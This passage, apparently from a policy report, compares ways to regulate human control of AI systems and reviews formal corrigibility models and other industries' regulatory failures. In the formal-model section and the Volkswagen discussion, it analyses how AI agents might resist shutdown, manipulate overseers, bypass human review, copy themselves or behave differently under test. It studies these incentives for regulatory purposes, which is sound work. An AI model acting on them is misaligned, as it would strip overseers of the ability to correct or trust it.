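The case for outcome requirements rests on firms knowing their own operations better than a regulator does. The company with the invoice agent knows how quickly its bank can recall a payment, which suppliers often change their account details and which staff have time to spare at the end of the month. A regulator would have to find this out for every company separately. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, assume that firms can generally work out how to reach a public goal more easily than the government. They also assume that firms lack the motivation to pay for the goal or to reveal what they know, so the government has to regulate. An outcome requirement lets the government use a firm's knowledge without having to collect it.

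Letting companies choose how to meet a requirement can save a lot of money. Suppose two companies must each be able to refuse any payment or recover it within a day. The first can buy a 24-hour hold from its bank for €5,000 a year. The second pays through a system that settles instantly, so it has to hire reviewers for €60,000. Together they spend €65,000. A rule that made both hire reviewers would cost them €120,000, and the first company's money would be no safer. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), which summarises a workshop of American regulators and researchers, counts this freedom to find the cheapest means among the main strengths of outcome requirements.

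They also expect outcome requirements to work better when new technologies and hazards appear. If the company replaces its agent with one that negotiates with suppliers and pays them by a different route, the requirement to "refuse any payment, or recover it within a day" still applies, but a rule about a 30-minute hold on bank transfers might no longer cover anything. Under an outcome requirement, a firm can also adopt a better control and keep the savings. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a rule prescribing a technology can remove the incentive to look for a better one.

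A uniform outcome requirement still wastes some money, because firms with very different costs all have to reach the same level. Being able to stop within one minute costs almost nothing for a tool that ranks job applicants, but it could be very expensive for a system that runs a chemical process, where a safe halt may take hours.

### What can go wrong with an outcome

An outcome requirement works only if someone can tell whether the firm has met it. Coglianese and Nash distinguish outcomes that an inspector can measure, such as a smokestack's emissions, from outcomes that someone has to predict, such as the safety of a nuclear plant, which is estimated by computer simulation. Control of AI involves both kinds. An inspector can order an invoice agent to stop and time how long it takes, but can only predict whether the reviewers would catch a well-forged invoice that arrives once in three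 years. If the regulator insists on one method of prediction and has to approve each firm's model, the rule regains much of the rigidity that outcome requirements are meant to avoid.

Precise wording makes compliance easier to measure, but it can leave room for the harm the rule was meant to prevent. The workshop discussed two versions of a rule on vegetation beside a railway. The loose version prohibits vegetation that creates a fire hazard or obstructs visibility, so the railway and the inspector can argue about what counts as a hazard. The tight version requires vegetation to stay at least three feet from the track. Anyone can check that with a tape measure, but a railway could comply while letting dry grass grow tall four feet away.

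Firms will aim at whatever the regulator measures. The Regulatory Review compares this to teachers who "teach to the test", and distinguishes it from outright fraud. Suppose a regulator judges the hiring tool's oversight by how often recruiters overturn its rankings. An employer can make its oversight look good by telling its recruiters to overturn one ranking in twenty, regardless of the applicants.

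A rule with a single goal also encourages firms to sacrifice other goals. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open, but many adults struggled to open them too and left them open. A rule that rewards only a fast stop could encourage developers to cut an agent off mid-task, leaving a database half changed.

A more basic difficulty is that small firms may not know what to do. Coglianese and Nash report that some firms would rather have exact instructions than search for a solution themselves. Decker found concerns that smaller firms would do too much or too little under broad goals, and that an industry of consultants would grow up to advise them. An employer with twelve staff and a hiring tool might make someone reread every application, which defeats the purpose of the tool, or might assume that the developer has taken care of oversight. If it hires a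 consultant, it will probably get a checklist of controls, which is in effect a mechanism requirement that no public body has examined.

### Naming the control instead

Mechanism requirements avoid many of these problems. An inspector can find a stop button or a log in minutes, and a second inspector will probably reach the same conclusion. Firms know in advance what to buy and roughly what it will cost. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that specific rules make policymakers responsible for achieving the goal, while broad principles shift part of that responsibility to firms and can leave gaps in accountability. According to Decker, some critics suspect that governments like broad goals because firms then take the blame for failures.

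Decker also found that regulators use prescriptive rules when a hazard is obvious, an industry's bad practice has to change sharply, or a simple rule is the most efficient solution. Some commentators believe that such rules will always be necessary as a backstop against catastrophic harm. If missing an outcome even once is intolerable, a fine for missing it comes too late. This is a serious argument for prescriptive rules on AI systems that could do great damage, although a regulator could also make firms demonstrate the outcome in a drill beforehand.

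The main drawback is that the regulator has to know the right mechanism. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and the ban might prevent the developer from checking whether it does. Even a sensible mechanism will suit some cases badly. The 30-minute hold in the invoice example delays an order of paper clips that nobody would dispute and is probably too short for a €2 million transfer to a new supplier.

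Mechanisms also become outdated. An approval step suits a system that proposes one action and waits. It is much less useful for an agent that takes hundreds of small actions, or passes parts of its task to other agents, because the reviewer may see no single step worth refusing. By the time this becomes clear, firms have bought the approval software and trained people to use it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar effect in pollution control, where firms that must invest in particular equipment may come to rely on it and neglect changes to production that would reduce their use of polluting chemicals.

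A firm can comply in form only, like the invoice company whose one reviewer approved 250 payments an hour. Adding rules does not reliably fix this. In some of the cases Decker surveyed, too many rules caused confusion and inconsistent enforcement, so firms lost much of the predictability that had made this type of regulation attractive.

### How often a detailed rule pays for itself

Writers on both sides cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company evaded American emissions limits for seven years. Schuett and colleagues use it to show how firms game specific rules, and the Regulatory Review uses it to show how firms abuse the freedom that outcome requirements give them. Both can be right, because an emissions limit sets a specific number for an outcome. A rule can be specific or general whether it names an outcome or a mechanism.

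*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the first of these choices. Lawmakers decide what a "rule" requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a "standard" requires afterwards. (Kaplow's standards are not the technical standards that CEN and CENELEC write.) A rule can state an outcome, as in "Stop the agent within one minute", and a standard can ask for mechanisms, as in "Install appropriate controls".

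A rule that settles the details in advance costs more to write than a general standard that leaves them to be decided later, but it costs less to apply to each case. Suppose a detailed rule on stopping AI agents costs 10 units to write and 0.1 to apply to each case, while a general standard costs 2 to write and 0.5 to apply. For n cases, the rule costs 10 + 0.1n and the standard costs 2 + 0.5n, so both cost 12 at 20 cases. The standard costs less below that number (4.5 against 10.5 for five cases), and the rule costs less above it (20 against 52 for 100 cases).

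This assumes that the rule remains useful. If new technology makes it obsolete, someone has to rewrite it. Each new version costs the full 10 and saves 0.4 per case, so it must last for 25 cases to recover its cost. At five cases a month, that takes five months. The table gives the total cost of the rule over five years, or 300 cases. The general standard would cost 152 over the same period however often the technology changes, because the word "appropriate" would not need rewriting.

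| How long each version of the rule lasts | Versions in five years | Total cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1 | 40 |
| One year | 5 | 80 |
| Five months | 12 | 150 |
| Three months | 20 | 230 |

The result depends heavily on the number of cases. With 50 a month instead of five, the rule costs 500 even if each version lasts only three months, while the standard costs 1,502. The result also depends on the cost of a revision. If changing a few figures costs 3 instead of 10, the rule's total for the twenty versions in the last row falls to 97, well below the standard's 152. Lawmakers can lower the cost of revision by putting the details most likely to change, such as time limits, in an annex that an agency can amend quickly.

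In practice, the agency may not rewrite the rule in time. Suppose a rule fits the technology for three months but stays in force for a year, so that it is outdated for 45 of the year's 60 cases. Over that year, the rule costs 16 units and the standard costs 32. The rule is still better unless each outdated decision does more than about 0.36 units of harm. An outdated rule requiring a stop button might do almost no harm when applied to an office tool, but it could do enormous harm when applied to an agent that can work around the button.

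Kaplow's reasoning also suggests treating developers and deployers differently. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so a regulator could judge each one individually under a general standard. Thousands of employers may use hiring tools, and it would be wasteful for each to pay someone to work out what the law means. The AI Act partly follows this approach, setting mostly outcomes for developers and some more concrete duties for deployers, but it leaves every employer to work out how much "support" an overseer needs.

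### Ordering a firm to plan

Management requirements intervene when a firm plans, rather than when it acts or when its actions take effect. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for them when a regulator can neither measure the result nor name the right control. The two dimensions of their model are how much it costs the government to assess the result and how similar the firms are, both to one another and over time.

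| | Result cheap to assess | Result costly to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Firms similar, technology stable | Outcome or mechanism requirement | Mechanism requirement |
| Firms varied or technology changing | Outcome requirement | Management requirement |

Assessing the result can include assessing a reliable proxy for it. For example, a regulator can calculate a factory's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the process, without needing detectors to measure them.

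A management requirement makes sense in the bottom right cell, but it is not guaranteed to work. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms are unlikely to carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulation makes them take the public goal seriously. Some laws do not require firms to carry out their plans at all. A Massachusetts law, for example, only required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals. Planning may still help, because a firm that has to look for problems sometimes finds solutions that also save it money.

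Coglianese and Crum argue that AI as a whole belongs in that cell. AI tools differ in purpose, design and training data, they change quickly, and their possible harms are too varied for a regulator to specify an acceptable output for each. Coglianese and Crum would have every firm identify what could go wrong, take precautions, check whether these work, revise them, and keep records that regulators or outside auditors could examine. The requirements would increase with the worst harm a tool could plausibly do and with any record of past failures. They still accept narrow rules for well-defined risks. Regulators could require an AI braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes, or a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

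Coglianese and Crum leave open how the rule should describe the human overseer's job, and one of their examples shows why this matters. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the person monitoring it was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. But a company could test thoroughly at night and still depend on a monitor who isn't looking at the road.

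Their argument is also stronger for AI's outputs than for people's control over it. A hiring tool and an invoice agent produce nothing alike, but an inspector can see whether either of them has stopped. Coglianese and Lazer's model therefore gives different answers for different abilities:

- Refusal, including shutdown, is cheap to assess in ordinary conditions, and the systems vary widely, so an outcome requirement fits. Assessing a stop is harder if the system might resist it.
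- Rollback fits an outcome requirement when an inspector can try it out, for instance by asking the company to recover a test payment.
- Correction is harder to place. An inspector can check that a changed decision took effect, but not so easily that the system's behaviour has changed for good.
- Review is the best candidate for a management requirement, at least until someone finds a cheap way to tell whether a person has really examined an output.

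Logs, which support all four, can look much the same in every firm, so a mechanism requirement is probably enough for them.

### Principles first, detail later

The best form may also change over time. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles for developers of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as a requirement to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely supervise how developers comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Governments would then write more specific rules as good practice emerges. Schuett and colleagues count everything less specific than a rule as a "principle", so the term covers both broad outcome requirements and management requirements.

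Schuett and colleagues would decide the level of detail separately for each requirement. A specific rule makes sense if people understand the risk well, know what behaviour reduces it and need legal certainty. Who should write the detail depends on who has the expertise, who can update it quickly and whose interests match the public's. They applied these criteria to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. They concluded that lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report about their models, but should keep requirements on screening training data fairly abstract for now.

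The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if any assumption is wrong. Two of the assumptions look sound at the end of 2026: the risks are still changing quickly, and the largest developers can cope with legal uncertainty, as Anthropic did when it had to withdraw two models in June.

The assumption about regulators looks shakier. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to be better at judging a developer's safety measures than at designing them. That is plausible, but judging them still takes skilled staff. When the EU postponed its duties on human oversight, it had in effect followed the first recommendation without being ready for the other two. (The comparison is loose, since the EU's high-risk rules apply to many systems that are far from the frontier.)

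The pace of AI development in 2026 creates a further problem for the later stage, when governments are supposed to add detail. Good practice has to stay stable long enough for someone to write it down. Leading developers now release new models every few months, while the EU's standard on human oversight was still unfinished more than two years after the AI Act passed. Detailed rules that take this long to write could describe systems that nobody uses any more.

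Some detailed rules would stay useful much longer than others, though. Revoking an agent's access to a bank account or holding a payment for a day works much the same way whichever model the company uses, so a specific rule about either could last for years. A rule about how to detect a model that hides its actions might last only months. Governments could so write detailed rules early for controls outside the model and set only general principles for what happens inside it.

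Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that one of their assumptions, that developers' interests differ from the public's, could support either rules or principles. It might favour rules because firms cannot be trusted to interpret principles, but it might also favour principles because firms will look for loopholes in rules. They propose close supervision to address both problems, which would be affordable for a few frontier developers but not for every company that uses an AI agent.

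### Safe harbours

A law can combine the two forms by stating an outcome and naming one accepted way to achieve it. Decker found that regulators rarely use either form in a pure version, and that they may accompany goals with guidelines or safe harbours. The invoice law could require a company to be able to refuse any payment or recover it within a day, and add that a company with a matching program and a 24-hour hold automatically complies. A small firm would then know exactly what to build, and a large firm could still use a better design if it showed that the design works. The regulator could focus its reviews on unusual designs.

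A safe harbour can also be easier to change than the law. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep the power to decide whether following a voluntary standard counts as compliance, as the European Commission does with harmonised standards. If criminals learned to defeat the matching program, the regulator could stop counting its use as compliance without changing the legal duty.

The safe harbour risks becoming the only design anyone builds. Suppose the approved design costs 10, and a firm has its own design that costs 6 and works better. If the regulator rejects the firm's design, the firm pays a fine of 20 and then another 10 for the approved design. If the probability of rejection is q, the firm's own design has an expected cost of 6 + 30q, so the approved design is cheaper whenever q is above about 13%. A firm that faces an inexperienced regulator and a vaguely worded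 outcome could easily think rejection is likelier than that.

Other businesses would reinforce the choice. Software companies would sell the approved design, auditors would learn to check for it and insurers might ask for it. After a few years the law would still state an outcome, but in practice the industry would face a mechanism requirement, which would become outdated like any other. The approved design may also be poor from the start. Schuett and colleagues warn that industry can dominate the bodies that write standards, and a firm on such a body has an obvious interest in writing the standard around the control it already sells.

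A regulator could reduce the risk by assessing alternative designs before firms build them. A firm whose idea failed the assessment would then pay 10 for the approved design and no fine, so proposing something better would cost it little more than the application. Safe harbours could also expire after a fixed period, which would force someone to check whether they still work. Making the protection depend partly on the result would help even more. For example, a company with the approved 24-hour hold might have to recover a test payment every three months and lose its safe harbour if it failed.

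## Formal models of an AI system that accepts correction

Most regulated products have controls that work the same way whenever someone uses them. An AI agent, however, can act on its surroundings, which may include its own controls. For example, an invoice agent with broad permissions could switch off its log or start a copy of itself on another server. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) illustrates the difference with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero cannot affect whether people turn it off, so whether it stops depends only on them. If a system can interfere with its own shutdown, whether it stops also depends on its goals.

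Researchers use mathematical models to study what must be true for an AI system to accept correction, and so what a rule would have to ensure. In these models, saying that a system has beliefs and preferences means only that it acts as if it did. The models can't show how often real systems resist correction, which tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) examine by inserting stop requests into recorded agent tasks.

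### Four conditions, and a reward that is hard to set

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They set four minimum conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
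- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new systems that it creates.

A stop button on the invoice agent helps with only part of the first condition. The agent could stop whenever someone presses the button and still describe a doubtful payment as routine, ignore a broken log, or pass half its invoices to a second agent that has no stop button.

Soares and colleagues prove that a reward for shutting down on command can be too small, so that the system tries to prevent the command, or too large, so that it tries to cause it. They assume a system that always picks the action with the highest expected score, where the score depends on its task if nobody presses the shutdown button and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The system can interfere to cut that probability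 to 0.1, but doing so lowers the task's value to 9. If an obedient shutdown is worth c, the expected score is 5 + 0.5c for leaving the button alone and 8.1 + 0.1c for interfering, so the system interferes whenever c is below 7.75. If it can instead raise the probability of a press to 0.9 with the same loss of task value, it does so whenever c is above 10.25.

Between those values the system does not interfere with the button, but the range shrinks as interference takes less effort. If interference takes no effort, only c = 10 works, and the designer has to keep the reward exactly equal to whatever the task is worth at the time. Even then the system is only indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

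Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would be enough, because the system would still gain from any interference that the penalty's definition leaves out. The three-foot rule on railway vegetation had the same weakness.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make the system uncertain about what people want rather than rewarding it for obeying. The system aims to benefit a person but is uncertain how good or bad a proposed action would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the system off.

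Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A person who never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to that person is worth 6. If the person errs with probability e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, so by its own estimate the system does better to bypass them.

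The limit on e falls as the system becomes more confident. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −10 and only the probability changes.

| System's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the system thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A system that is certain of the person's preferences gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error gives it a reason not to. The proof assumes that the system aims to benefit the person, that it makes only one decision, and that asking has no downside. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of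 the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain system asks so often that it is of little use.

In this game, then, good review and acceptance of correction depend on each other, and a rule that secures only one of them may fail. Suppose a law requires excellent reviewers, who err 10% of the time. Deferring to them is worth 5, but a system that wrongly puts their error rate at 50% will still act without asking. Suppose another law requires the system always to ask, and the company employs one reviewer with 14.4 seconds per invoice. If that reviewer errs half the time, asking is worth less than not asking, and above 60% it does net harm. (How often real overseers err is a matter for experiments.)

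The two laws are not equally risky, though. Requiring the system to ask never lets through a bad action that the system would have avoided on its own. The reviewer may wrongly reject good actions, but a company can usually pay a wrongly rejected invoice the next day. A law that lets the system judge when its overseer is too unreliable to obey gives up much of the control it was meant to protect, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reasonably say that a self-driving car should not offer its off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

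### When the system is confident or knows more

In the game, whether the system asks first depends on how often it believes the user errs. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. It believes the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure the user would like the hotel. The expected value is 40 if it books at once and 40.5 if it first asks a user whose answers are always accurate. The assistant therefore does better to book without asking if it puts the chance of a misleading answer above about 1.2%. If its starting beliefs are wrong, it may bypass a perfectly reliable user. The game was attractive because designers can't write down people's preferences correctly, but Neth doubts that correct beliefs about them would be easier to write down.

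Neth also objects that the proof needs a system that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Real systems can at best approximate that rule. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's mistake in describing the possible goals can also remove the incentive to obey. And if the system can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) traces this condition back to the original paper on the game.

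The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It still assumes that the person is rational and shares the system's aims, that the system can ask the person without penalty, and that there is only one decision. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code works with. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

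| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The average payoff is then 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average payoff is 7/4. The AI therefore does better by sometimes bypassing a person who reasons perfectly and wants the same thing.

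If the person could also see the code's version, asking every time would be worth 2, the best possible result. This supports rules that make a system show reviewers the information it has. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person only some of the information they lack can make the AI defer less often. A law that requires a system to show only a few facts could therefore weaken the deference it was meant to support.

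### Thornley's theorems and the reply to them

Thornley proves three theorems about what a system would do about a shutdown button if its preferences meet certain general conditions. The theorems do not assume that the system aims at anyone's benefit.

| Result | Assumptions about the system |
|---|---|
| If it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, it tries to prevent a press; if it prefers the opposite, it tries to cause one | Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available; its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C); it prefers better chances of a preferred outcome; it doesn't mind shifts in probability between outcomes it ranks equally; it thinks at least one step ahead; it is indifferent to interference with the button as such |
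| If it has many preferences among runs of equal length, it also has many between runs of different lengths | The first two assumptions above, and completeness: for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent |
| If it is at all patient, it will sometimes give up part of its goal now to control the button later | The same three assumptions; it cares only about how far it achieves its goal at each step and when shutdown comes; it sometimes accepts less now for more later |

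To illustrate the second theorem, Thornley imagines a system that finds between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Between two runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the system can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and by the first theorem this gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

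A designer who wants to avoid these results has to drop one of the assumptions without making the system useless. Thornley proposes dropping completeness. The system would have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would never give anything up to make a run longer or shorter. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, recounts that Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to do this in small grid games, but objects that it sacrifices too much performance. If a short game yields one coin and a longer game 99, such an agent picks each length half the time and averages 50 coins, while an ordinary agent would nearly always get 99.

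Thorstad also argues that the first theorem leaves out the request itself. An urgent human request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so a system that gives weight to people's wishes may prefer to stop after receiving one, even if it would otherwise have carried on. A further theorem, by Krakovna and Kramár, predicts resistance in unfamiliar situations, but it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible, since models apply what they learned from similar cases.

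These are good replies to the claim that resistance is the normal result. They are less useful to a regulator, who can't assume that a system gives enough weight to people's wishes, because that is one of the things a rule on human control must ensure.

### Designs that come with a proof

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to make a system accept changes to its goal, including shutdown, without losing performance. The system first gets an option to refuse any change at no loss of value, so it has no reason to resist in ways that lower the value it gets. Each action is then scored at the value it would have if the system refused, plus a small bonus if the system accepts. Suppose a robot assigns a value of 10 to going straight to its target and refusing shutdown, 9 to taking a detour to press a button that blocks shutdown requests, and 6 to going straight and accepting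 shutdown. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting scores 10.1, while going straight and refusing scores 10 and the detour scores at most 9.1. The robot gets its score when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, so it gains nothing by protecting its future.

Hudson proves that a system with the new goal accepts changes and does as well as it would with the old goal until a request to change arrives. The theorem assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that an action has the same outside effects whichever goal led to it. The requests must come through designated channels, and blocking those channels must leave the system at least slightly worse off. A developer would still have to make sure that training produces the new goal.

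*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single score with five, in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. If the task's value has an upper limit and the weights on the five scores are far enough apart, no gain on the task can make up for a breach of the others. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval and leaves the switch alone, even with an imperfect overseer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the related aim of keeping a system's preferences about its task independent of its preferences about shutdown.

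Nayebi's guarantee over many decisions is much weaker. It requires every safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with γ, the weight the system gives the next step relative to the present one. The smallest margin is less than the fourth priority's weight, and the quantity is more than eight times that weight multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, so the theorem covers only extremely impatient systems, whereas Thornley argues that useful agents need patience. Even with γ = 0.1, the upper bound on the chance of failure over ten steps is more than a billion times the system's error. The real chance may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

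Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system can do net harm and that a beneficial one can resist correction. To show that the five-score design is beneficial, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the system off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and that switching it off does no harm on average. Here too, accepting correction has little value without good review. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that extra autonomy cannot harm the person if it benefits the system, but the proof assumes a structure that ties their interests together (a "Markov potential game"). A regulator would have to establish that a real product has that structure before relying on the result.

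### Whether anyone can check

No test can tell, for every possible system and environment, whether the system will ever resist correction. Nayebi proves this by considering an agent that runs another program and resists correction only if that program finishes. A test that always gave the right answer would therefore also show whether any given program finishes. This is the "halting problem", and computer scientists have long known that no procedure can solve it.

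The result applies only to behaviour without a time limit, and it does not rule out proofs about a particular design. Nayebi shows that a verifier can check efficiently whether a system stays corrigible for a fixed number of steps. A law could therefore require evidence about an eight-hour shift or the next 10,000 actions, although an agent that passes such a check might still resist correction afterwards. A demand for proof that any system will always accept correction would be impossible to meet.

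### What a rule has to cover besides the switch

A requirement to install a switch covers only the equipment. An outcome requirement such as "the system stops within one minute of a command, with probability at least p" also covers the system's conduct, because a firm fails it if the agent works around the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act imposes no such requirement, since its standing duty is only to maintain a technical capability.

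The time limit in a precise outcome requirement starts only when someone gives the command to stop. An agent can therefore keep the firm's record perfect by preventing the command, either by hiding a forged invoice or by persuading the overseer that stopping would be a mistake. A drafter could close this gap by also requiring that the system not influence whether people give the command, except by informing them accurately. The rule should also specify what has to stop. *Human Control* (2023) defines shutdown to include any subagents, so an invoice agent has not shut down if its subagent is still paying invoices.

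Mechanisms are most useful where the system can't interfere with them. The outbox company's 24-hour hold protects the company whatever the agent's goals are, as long as the agent can't alter the matching program or send instructions to the intermediary that holds the money. Such an agent is in the same position as MuZero with respect to payments. If the company later gives the agent access to the matching program, an inspector may see no change in the hold or the program, but the protection will then depend on how the agent behaves.

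## What other industries learned

Formal models describe idealised systems, but builders, carmakers, stockbrokers and oil companies have worked under real outcome and mechanism requirements for decades. Their worst failures show in detail how each kind of rule can break down, but not how often, because inquiries follow disasters and hardly anyone writes about rules that worked. They also can't show what would have happened under the other kind of rule in the same circumstances.

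Better evidence is scarce. Since the early 1990s, American agencies have been under orders to prefer outcome requirements wherever feasible, yet Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese write in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review) that they know of no systematic study comparing outcome and mechanism requirements on the same problem.

### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

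New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced a patchwork of costly rules with a national system based on outcomes. The building code required "adequate resistance to penetration by, and the accumulation of, moisture from the outside". Builders used their new freedom to clad houses and apartment blocks cheaply in flat panels and synthetic stucco. Water got behind the cladding and the buildings rotted. The damage began to appear in the mid-1990s but became a national scandal only in 2002. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites estimates of up to 18,000 affected homes, and many apartment blocks as well.

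The clause on moisture gave no figure for "adequate". An official inquiry, which May summarises, found too little detail about moisture from outside, no approved methods for making a building weathertight and no adequate system for certifying products such as wall cladding. The standards did cover weatherproofing in this clause, but the wording gave an inspector little help with an unfamiliar kind of wall. Bennear and Coglianese go too far when they write that the standards covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing.

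The inspectors were weak too. A developer could have a building certified by the local council or by a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept. The Act specified no inspections during construction. Neither councils nor certifiers could judge how the new cladding would perform, many certifiers were poorly trained, and councils that wanted development were reluctant to be strict. Developers could choose both where to build and who would approve the work, and May describes the result as a race to the bottom.

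Similar cladding also leaked in Vancouver and in parts of the United States, where the building codes were more prescriptive, which suggests that the outcome requirement alone did not cause the leaks. Vancouver suspended the cladding's use until Canada had updated its code, and American code writers revised theirs. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules as well, but would have noticed and dealt with them sooner. That conclusion is reasonable, but the three places had different builders and climates, so this is far from a controlled comparison.

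The inquiries recommended keeping the outcome-based code, and the Building Act of 2004 kept it. The Act changed the institutions around the code instead. It abolished the central building authority, introduced licensing for builders and required the bodies that approve building work to become accredited.

The AI Act's phrase "effectively overseen" closely resembles "adequate resistance" because both depend on standards and inspectors to define the crucial word, and these were not ready when the law passed. Poor review, like rot, can also stay hidden for years. If recruiters approve a hiring tool's mistaken rejections, the applicants may never find out. An AI rule that lets developers choose and pay their own certifiers could easily lead certifiers to compete by being lenient in the same way.

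An inspector cannot test a new wall against ten winters of rain, but can order an AI agent to stop and see within minutes whether it does. Each New Zealand owner had to repair a separate building, while a developer can often correct every copy of a model that it runs in one update. But because models are easy to copy, a fault can also reach every customer on the day of release, long before any pattern of complaints appears.

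### Volkswagen and the test it recognised

American emissions law required a much more precise outcome from Volkswagen. From the 2009 model year, its new diesel cars could emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile over their full useful life. The company chose the technology to meet this limit. Regulators measured the result by running a car on laboratory rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use.

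Volkswagen installed software that recognised laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the tests and much less on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times.

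Volkswagen offered regulators technical excuses for more than a year and carried out a recall that made little difference. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its next year's diesel cars. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software. American regulators responded by adding tests that they would not describe to carmakers in advance. The EU made driving on real roads part of its approval test from 2017, at first allowing cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

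The emissions limit was clear, and the ban on defeat devices already covered what Volkswagen did. The weakness was that the company knew the exact conditions under which regulators tested its cars. Under a rule on AI shutdown, a drill would likewise prove little if the developer knew beforehand when it would happen and what form it would take. The developer could put its best engineers on duty for the drill, or connect the agent to fewer outside systems than usual.

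AI could make the problem worse. Volkswagen employees had to write the software and keep it secret, so investigators could find the code and question the people who wrote it. A model trained on large amounts of text may respond differently to situations that look like tests even if nobody intended it to, which would leave regulators with no defeat device to ban and no one to question about it. Volkswagen's software also detected tests from a handful of physical signs, so an ordinary drive was enough to expose it. A language model can react to any detail of the text and tools it receives, so it is considerably harder to make a test resemble ordinary use.

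The investigators could learn what millions of cars were doing by examining a few, because cars of the same model ran the same software. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that a developer serves to everyone in the same form, but it applies less once customers add their own instructions, tools and further training.

### A rule for software that trades

Stock trading is the closest of these industries to AI agents in speed. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission explained a new rule for brokers, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program can send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

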